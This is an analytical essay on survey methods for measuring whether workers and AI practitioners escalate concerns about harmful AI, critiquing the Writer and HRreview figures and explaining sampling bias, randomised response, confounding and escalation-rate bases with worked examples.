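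HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output at work. Three in ten felt unsafe raising concerns internally about harmful or unethical AI behaviour, for fear of retaliation, but 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

If both employee figures cover all 1,200 employees, about 336 had seen bad output and about 360 felt unsafe reporting it. Anywhere from zero to 336 employees could be in both groups. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would be about 100 people, or 8% of employees.

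HRreview's headline describes employees as staying silent, but the article gives no figure for how many people kept quiet about what they had seen. Some who felt unsafe may have reported it anyway, as all 30 of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers did despite many of them being afraid. Others may have felt safe but corrected the output themselves.

The contrast with executives is also less stark than it looks. If 70% of the staff at every company felt safe, an executive who said that employees were generally comfortable would be right about most of them. To show that executives were mistaken, Writer would have to compare their answers with those of employees at their own companies, and its published figures do not include that comparison. Executives may well be too optimistic, though, since staff who are afraid to report a problem are unlikely to tell them so.

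Comparing Writer's three in ten with Movchan's 82% does not show that people who build AI are more frightened than people who use it. Writer asked how safe people felt, while Movchan asked whether fear had ever kept them quiet. An employee who feels safe now could still remember staying quiet under a previous manager.

### Why AI users cannot stand in for AI practitioners

Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes the employees it surveyed as "non-technical". Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists six departments of equal size: human resources, finance, legal, marketing, sales and "CS", which is probably customer service or customer success. It does not list engineering or data science. Some of the executives may manage AI systems, but the figures on bad output and fear of reporting come from the employees.

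These employees mostly see a system's faults from the outside. A recruiter might notice that a tool keeps ranking women's applications lower. An engineer at the company that built it might know that the training data came from an employer that had mostly hired men, that the team skipped a test for this bias, and that a manager approved the release anyway. To raise her concern, the engineer would have to challenge a decision, possibly her own boss's, rather than just report a bad output as the recruiter would.

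They also have different people to tell and different ways of handling the problem informally. The recruiter could ignore the rankings or complain to her IT department, which might pass the complaint to the vendor. She cannot retrain the model, but the engineer may be able to, and could quietly fix the fault and remove the evidence of it in the process.

The engineer and the recruiter face different risks in speaking up. The engineer may own shares whose value depends on the launch, or work in a specialised field where a few companies employ most of the people she knows. The recruiter may worry about seeming to resist AI. In Writer's survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who could not or would not use AI, and 77% said that employees who refused to become proficient in it would not be considered for promotion. According to HRreview, the report warned that such pressure could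 discourage people from raising problems.

Writer's figure therefore cannot be adjusted to estimate practitioners' fear, which could be higher or lower than that of office staff. Engineers may feel safer because their skills are in demand and questioning a model is part of their job, or less safe because they would be criticising their own team's product.

### Writer's interest and the meaning of "sabotage"

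Writer sells a platform that it says gives companies "full governance and granular control" over AI agents, so evidence that businesses have lost control of AI helps sell its product. After describing the failings of other companies, Writer says it built its platform around what they lack. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* of the project includes a client testimonial praising the firm's ability to "plug into the zeitgeist". This may have influenced the survey's questions and which results the company promoted, but it does not make the answers false.

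In the most publicised result, Fortune (2026) reported that 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. According to Writer, examples of sabotage included entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. Yet Writer also reports that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public tools. Since that is more than the share who admitted to any sabotage, many of them evidently did not consider it sabotage, or the two questions were asked differently.

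The most relevant example here is refusing to use AI. An employee who stops using a tool because its output is biased is handling a concern informally, but under Writer's description she could count as a saboteur. Her company might then train her to use the tool more, when it should have asked her what was wrong with the tool.

Writer's own descriptions of its survey also vary. Its press release lists respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Benelux, France and Germany, while its report page adds Australia and omits Ireland and Benelux. HRreview describes the whole sample as British. In the press release, 35% of executives "aren't very confident" they could shut down an AI agent that was causing damage, but Writer's article on the results says they admitted they couldn't do so immediately. The figures on fear of reporting may also have changed as they were repeated,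 and HRreview does not quote the question employees answered.

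## How the surveys are designed and what their figures can support

The table compares ten of the surveys described so far. Conditions are features of a workplace, such as whether staff feel safe or have a reporting channel. Intention is what people say they would do, and behaviour is what they say they have done.

| Survey | Who answered | How many | What it covered | Did it measure escalation? |
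|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doteveryone | Technology workers in Britain | 1,010, of whom 287 had seen a harmful decision | Behaviour | Partly. Formal reports and passing remarks to a manager counted as one answer |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Machine learning researchers | 306 for the question on autonomous weapons | Intention | No |
| Widder and colleagues | Software engineers with ethical concerns | 115 | Behaviour, in people's own words | Individual cases, but no rate |
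| Olson and colleagues | Software practitioners | 217, of whom 123 saw the main questions | Conditions and behaviour | No, only sharing views with senior colleagues |
| Baldwin and colleagues | People in AI development | 414, with most results from 307 | Knowledge and everyday practice | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Developers who adapt existing models | 86 | Behaviour (precautions) | No |
| Reuel and colleagues | Senior staff, one per organisation | 1,000 | Conditions (formal governance) | No |
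| Movchan | "AI workers" | Not given in press coverage | Behaviour (silence in meetings) | No |
| Writer | Office staff who use AI | 1,200 | Conditions (fear of reporting) | No |
| AIWI | Staff of six frontier AI companies | No results yet | Conditions and channels | Unclear |

None of the surveys with results fully measured escalation, which requires asking whom people told, which route they used and whether the recipient had a duty to respond.

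Whistleblowing researchers have had a better survey design for decades. Bjørkelo and Bye's *On the Appropriatness of Research Design* describes the questionnaires that the Merit Systems Protection Board, a US government agency, has used with federal employees since the 1980s. Employees mark which of 18 kinds of wrongdoing they have personally observed in the past 12 months, then answer questions about the most serious one. Asking first what employees observed separates those who saw nothing from those who saw something and kept quiet.

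The template would need some changes for AI work. Its list includes bribes and sexual harassment, whereas an AI list might include a skipped safety test or a misleading slide about a model's failures. Asking about the most serious problem also raises the reporting rate, because people report severe wrongdoing more often, a pattern from earlier research that Fischer et al. (2024) note in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*.

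### One set of answers, several escalation rates

Suppose 1,000 practitioners answer such a questionnaire, and 400 of them had a concern in the past year. Of those, 150 fixed the fault themselves and saw no need to tell anyone. The other 250 thought someone with authority needed to know, and 200 of them told such a person, but only 100 used a recognised route that required a response.

| Base | People in the base | Share who escalated |
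|---|---|---|
| All practitioners | 1,000 | 10% |
| Those who had a concern | 400 | 25% |
| Those who thought someone with authority needed to know | 250 | 40% |
| Those who told someone with authority | 200 | 50% |

The 100 people who escalated are the same in every row. If the researcher also counts informal conversations with managers as escalation, the rate among the 250 rises to 80%. A company could then correctly cite the survey as showing that eight in ten of its staff speak up when it matters, while a critic could correctly cite it as showing that only one in ten used the proper channel in a year.

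The 10% figure helps predict how many reports a company will receive, but it is a poor measure of willingness to report, since most of the 1,000 had nothing to raise. The 40% is a better measure of whether people use the channel when they think they should. But it excludes the 150 who fixed a fault quietly, some of whom may have been wrong to think nobody else needed to know. A careful survey would publish both the 25% and the 40%.

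Percentages in real surveys can also have different bases. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. The 5,318 who finished it were 5.3% of those invited, and the 4,260 included in the analysis were 4.3%. They also report that 17% of respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries. This figure is 714 of all 4,260 respondents, but only 3,765 had named a country, and the share among them was 19%. These differences are small and don't change the main findings, and readers can spot them only because the paper gives the counts.

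### What a margin of error covers

In Olson's survey, 30 of 121 respondents (24.8%) said they were rarely or never able to intervene when they noticed an ethical issue. The usual formula for a 95% interval around a percentage is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of people in the base. Here *p* is 0.248 and *n* is 121, so the margin is 0.077 and the interval runs from about 17% to 32%. If researchers drew many random samples of this size and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. So even with perfect sampling, the true figure could easily be one in six or nearly one in three.

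The formula assumes that chance alone decided who answered, which was not true of Olson's paid volunteers.

Self-selection can distort survey results much more than chance does. For example, suppose 20% of the practitioners in an industry of 10,000 have kept a serious concern to themselves. Because the topic interests them, 10% of them reply to a survey about silence, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. The survey gets 200 replies from each group and reports that 50% of practitioners have kept quiet, with an interval of 45% to 55%, although the true figure is 20%. In an industry ten times as large with the same response rates, the interval would shrink to between 48% and 52%, but the estimate would still be 30 percentage points too high.

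The error could also go the other way, if people who are afraid to speak up at work are also afraid to answer surveys. Researchers often adjust their results so that the sample matches the population by age, gender or job. This helps only if the people who replied resemble those of the same age, gender and job who did not. In the invented industry, a young female engineer with a grievance is still four times as likely to reply as one without.

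It is hard to define the population that a sample of AI practitioners should match. O'Donovan and colleagues found no existing list of AI researchers to draw from, so they surveyed people who had written papers posted online. That method misses engineers who build products but never publish, and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents what worried them most about AI, but not what they had done about a worry at work.

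Readers should therefore be wary of the word "representative". In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed a representative sample but used the term inconsistently. Tahaei and colleagues also cite British health surveys that all aimed to represent the nation. One put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%, although their figures for the white majority agreed. A sample can be sound overall and still be unreliable for a small group, such as AI practitioners in a survey of all technology workers.

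### Anonymity and verification

Checking that respondents work at a company makes it harder to promise them anonymity. Sending the survey to work email addresses gives good evidence that the recipients are employees, but frightened employees may not believe that their answers are anonymous. An open link is less alarming, but people outside the company can also use it to respond.

A few impostors can badly distort figures on rare events. Suppose 200 genuine employees reply and eight of them (4%) say they have suffered retaliation. If ten impostors also reply and all say the same, the total becomes 18 out of 210, or nearly 9%. The same ten people would barely affect a common answer. If half of the genuine employees had said yes to a question, ten more yes answers from impostors would raise the figure only from 50% to 52%.

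Collecting details about respondents creates a similar conflict. AIWI lets respondents skip any question but tells them that more detail will give a more accurate picture. Without employers' names, a researcher cannot tell whether 20 complaints of retaliation come from one company or from six. But a manager who saw each respondent's employer, team and length of service might quickly work out who had complained.

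Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested whether asking for identifying details affects reporting. In a phone survey, they asked 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about harassment by supervisors. For a random subset, the interviewers did not ask for the worker's production team or the supervisor's name. Omitting these questions did not significantly increase reports of harassment, and without the answers the researchers could not tell whether a few supervisors were responsible or many. Among the teams they could identify, they estimated that 40% had at least one worker who had been sexually harassed, so the company could not solve the problem by dismissing a handful of people. Staff on a six-person AI safety team may be more worried about naming their team than workers in a large factory, so the result may not apply to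 them.

### What people say they would do

Few people have reported serious wrongdoing, and those who have are hard to find, so many researchers ask what people would do in a hypothetical case. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people intended to report than to whether they had reported.

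Only two of the reviewed studies measured both intention and action. According to Bjørkelo and Bye, the average correlation between intention and action was 0.05, which is close to zero. Taken at face value, this would make surveys of intention useless for predicting escalation.

Bjørkelo and Bye think the figure is probably too low because the studies asked about intentions after the behavior those intentions were supposed to predict. One of the two studies asked fast-food workers whether they would report a colleague who took or gave away French fries, and whether they had reported this kind of theft in the past year. A worker who had reported a colleague and suffered for it might say she would never do it again, and she would then count as someone who acted without intending to. Bjørkelo and Bye could not find a study that avoided this problem by asking people about their intentions first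 and later whether they had reported anything.

In *Intention without action?*, Oelrich (2021) compared actual and intended reporting within one questionnaire, though in different people. The survey covered 1,416 employees of companies in China, Germany and Russia in 2017. Those who had suspected a serious economic crime at their current company said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely").

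The published average implies that about 42% of the 233 people with a real case had reported it. The 935 people with an imagined case gave an average rating of 3.35, slightly on the willing side of undecided. Oelrich concludes that people are more inclined to report an imagined case than a real one. That fits the evidence, but the size of the gap is uncertain because a rating of 3.35 can't be converted directly into a percentage.

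Each extra point of fear, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with a drop of 0.32 points in reporting for real cases but only 0.08 for imagined ones. People responding to imagined cases seem to know that fear would discourage them but underestimate how much. In one of Oelrich's alternative analyses, however, the two groups differed little, so the fourfold gap is uncertain. The "fear" score also included doubts about whether the company would investigate the case thoroughly, which are closer to a sense of futility than to fear.

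People may misjudge other influences in the opposite direction. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which people expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to. Oelrich's respondents, however, underestimated the effect of their company's compliance measures, if anything. An AI company that asks its staff whether a new hotline would make them speak up should give their answers little weight.

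### Asking without exposing the respondent

People who have kept a concern quiet may not admit it to a researcher. Randomised response, which dates from 1965, protects them by adding chance to their answers. In one version that Boudreau and colleagues describe, each respondent rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a 1 or a 2 has to say "yes", whatever the truth, and everyone else answers honestly. Nobody who sees a "yes" can tell whether the respondent was answering honestly or following the roll.

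The researcher can still work out the overall share. Let *π* be the chance that the die forces a "yes", *p* the true share and *λ* the share of "yes" answers that the researcher records. Then

*λ* = *π* + (1 − *π*)*p*, which gives *p* = (*λ* − *π*)/(1 − *π*)

Suppose 600 practitioners answer the question "In the past year, have you kept a serious safety concern from everyone who could act on it?" and 320 say yes. The recorded share is 320/600, or 0.533, and *π* is one third. The estimated true share is (0.533 − 0.333)/0.667, or 30%. The die produces about 200 of the "yes" answers, and the other 120 come from the 400 people who answered honestly.

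This protection makes the estimate less precise. The 95% interval runs from 24% to 36%, whereas it would run from 26% to 34% if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. To get an interval that narrow with the die, the researcher would need 1,600 people instead of 600. Very few surveys of AI practitioners have been that large.

A bigger problem is that some people ignore the die. Someone who has never hidden a concern may refuse to say they have, even when the rules require it. If 50 of the 200 people who rolled a 1 or a 2 said "no", the researcher would record 270 "yes" answers and estimate the true share at 17.5% instead of 30%. With enough refusals, the estimate falls below zero, and *Controlling social desirability bias* notes that some studies have produced negative estimates.

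Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested such methods against what people had actually done. They recruited 6,505 people online to play a dice game in which players could win $2 by lying about the result. In one version, the researchers could see who had lied. They then asked all the players, either directly or with a randomised question, whether they had been honest. The forced "yes" method produced no more truthful answers than the direct question. Another method, in which people say only whether their answers to two different questions match, got more cheats to confess. But it also produced false confessions from honest players, which a researcher who saw only the higher total might have mistaken for greater honesty.

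Boudreau and colleagues avoided disobedience by having the survey software do the randomising. Workers knew that it automatically recorded about two in ten answers as complaints. The same formula applies, with *π* at 0.2. Under direct questioning, 1.8% of workers reported sexual harassment. Among workers whose answers the software could change, the estimate was 7.7%. Nobody checked these answers against actual events, but false positives are a less likely explanation for the higher estimate than in Höglinger and Jann's study, because the workers had no complicated instructions to misunderstand.

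The software method could suit an AI company that wants to track from year to year how often staff stay silent about concerns, if staff trust whoever runs it. Respondents can see that a die they roll themselves is random, but they have to trust that the software works as described. The company also could not investigate any single complaint as if it were certain to be real.

### Why psychological safety and escalation may go together

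If a survey finds that practitioners who feel safe escalate more of their concerns, feeling safe may be the cause, but there are at least three other explanations.

The same person rates the team's safety and reports whether she spoke up. Someone who likes her job may rate her team as safe and also remember speaking up, while a disillusioned colleague on the same team may do neither. In Edmondson's study of work teams, the link between safety and learning was much weaker when outside managers did the rating.

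Causation may also run in reverse. A practitioner will probably trust her managers more if they respond quickly and gratefully when she reports a flaw, and less if she suffers for reporting it. Bjørkelo and Bye describe a 1984 study of American federal employees in which those who had gone outside their organisation expected more retaliation than those who had stayed silent. Some of them had probably learned to expect retaliation from their experience of reporting, since fear of it is unlikely to have encouraged them to go to outsiders. Surveys of current staff also miss anyone who reported a problem and then lost their job, so the answers of those who remain may be too favourable.

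Careful companies may have both teams that feel safe and high rates of escalation, even if feeling safe does not make any individual more likely to escalate. For example, two companies might each have 100 practitioners with a serious concern. The careful company has a mandatory review that includes questions about risks, and 60% of them escalate, compared with 20% at the careless company. Within each company, the rate is the same whether or not people feel safe.

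| | Feel safe | Escalate | Feel unsafe | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Careless company | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Both together | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

In the combined figures, 52% of people who feel safe escalate, compared with 28% of people who don't. Within each company, however, feeling safe makes no difference to how often people escalate. A consultant who saw only the combined figures might recommend trust training to the careless company when it needed a review process. Comparing people within the same company would reveal the mistake, but this is often impossible when a survey lets respondents leave out their employer's name.

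### A model with both influences

To study speaking-up conditions and formal governance together, a researcher could fit a logistic model, which is the standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to several influences. Take only people who had a concern that they thought someone with authority needed to know about. Let *P* be the probability that such a person escalates it. Let *S* be 1 if speaking-up conditions are good and 0 if they are poor, and let *G* be 1 if the company has formal governance and 0 if it doesn't. The model is

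log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bS* + *cG* + *d*(*S* × *G*)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. The last term is the interaction, which equals *d* only when a workplace has both good conditions and formal governance. Each makes the other more effective if *d* is positive, while one partly replaces the other if *d* is negative, as when a confidential hotline matters most to people whose managers are hostile.

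With invented values of *a* = −2.2, *b* = 0.8, *c* = 0.4 and *d* = 1.0, the model gives these probabilities of escalation:

| | No formal governance | Formal governance |
|---|---|---|
| Poor speaking-up conditions | 10% | 14% |
| Good speaking-up conditions | 20% | 50% |

Introducing governance raises escalation by 30 percentage points where conditions are good but by only 4 where they are poor. A company that bought a reporting system for a frightened workforce would see little increase in escalation and might wrongly conclude that such systems do not work.

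Because the model works in odds, a *d* of zero would mean that governance multiplies the odds of escalating by about 1.5 in both kinds of workplace. The probability of escalating would still rise more where conditions were good (about 7 percentage points) than where they were poor (about 4). Researchers should therefore publish the predicted percentages as well as the coefficients.

Interactions are also hard to detect. Suppose 400 people with a suitable concern reply, 100 in each cell of the table, and their answers match the table as closely as whole numbers allow. The 95% interval for *d* would run from roughly −0.1 to 2.1. Because that range includes zero, researchers could not rule out that there was no interaction, even though governance did far more good in one kind of workplace than in the other. If a quarter of practitioners have such a concern in a given year, as in the earlier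 example, finding those 400 people would take 1,600 respondents. And because everyone at a company shares its formal policies, 400 people from six companies would give researchers only six examples of governance to compare.

Oelrich's analysis of real cases comes fairly close to this model. It covered 215 people and included their fear and the number of compliance measures at their company, such as a code of conduct, training or a compliance officer. Each additional measure roughly doubled the odds that a person had reported a suspected crime, and each extra point of fear cut the odds by about a third. But the analysis did not test for an interaction between the two, so it cannot show whether compliance measures work better where people are less afraid. Compliance measures also had no clear relation to fear, so they may have encouraged reporting in some way other than reducing fear, such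 as telling people what to do. Many AI concerns, unlike the fraud and corruption in these cases, do not involve crimes.

### Designs that would show more

In a vignette experiment, people read a short description of a situation and say what they would do, and the researcher randomly varies one detail. Half of the participants might read that their company has promised to answer every report within ten days, while the rest read nothing about replies. Any large difference between the groups must come from that detail, because participants were assigned to them at random. By varying the manager's attitude as well, the researcher could directly estimate how the promise's effect depends on that attitude.

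*Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments, with 4,316 participants in total, on whether people would report someone close to them. People were less willing to report a friend or someone they identified with, but more willing to report someone near their own rank than someone far above them. These effects largely cancelled out, so closeness seemed to make little difference overall. Both could matter in a small AI team, where the person responsible for a bad decision may be a friend, a boss or both. However, all 22 experiments measured intentions, and people may misjudge whether they would actually report someone.

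Laboratory experiments can measure behaviour instead. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, a 2023 laboratory study, tested a reporting system that punished misconduct only mildly and hesitantly. Almost nobody used it, and misconduct was more common than without the system. A laboratory game is very different from a product launch, but this is direct evidence that a reporting channel can do harm when reports have little consequence.

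Researchers can also plant a fault and see who mentions it. Bjørkelo and Bye describe a 1984 study in which 32 students read a professor's articles, which contained deliberate errors, and the researcher counted how many students pointed them out. An AI company could put a known flaw into a practice release and follow what happened to it. Everyone would face the same problem, so differences in how many faults people come across would not affect the results. The company would still have to find out afterwards who had noticed the flaw, and staff might resent the test if nobody had warned them such exercises take place.

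To learn whether a policy works, a company could introduce it in only some teams at first and survey staff in all teams before and after. Suppose escalation among people with a serious concern rises from 20% to 35% in the teams that get a new channel. In the other teams it rises from 20% to 27%, perhaps because a scandal elsewhere has made everyone more alert. The best estimate of the channel's effect is then 15 points minus 7, or 8 points. The comparison is fairest if the company chooses the first teams at random, because managers who volunteer for a new channel probably listen to their staff already.

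Such a company should also publish the number of concerns, because the escalation rate can fall even when managers hear about more problems. If training helps a team recognise 100 concerns a year instead of 50, and the number it escalates rises from 20 to 30, the rate falls from 40% to 30%. Repeated surveys can also help show the order of events. A researcher could measure in January how safe people feel, then ask in July what they did about any concern that arose in between. Their experience of reporting those concerns could not have influenced the January answers, though earlier experiences still could.

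All of these surveys rely on people to describe their own behaviour accurately. Höglinger and Jann mention a study that asked university graduates about their poor grades and compared the answers with the university's records. Misreporting was highest when a person asked the questions by phone, but remained high online. AI companies could similarly compare survey answers with their logs of reported concerns.

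Suppose 60 people in one division say they used the official channel last year, but the channel's log contains only 35 reports. Some of the 60 may have signed a joint report, and others may have told a manager who never passed it on. Matching each answer to a report would help explain the gap, but it would require names, so an outside body that staff trust would have to hold both sets of records. Comparing totals for each division protects people better and would still show where concerns go missing. The log can also show how long each person waited for a reply.
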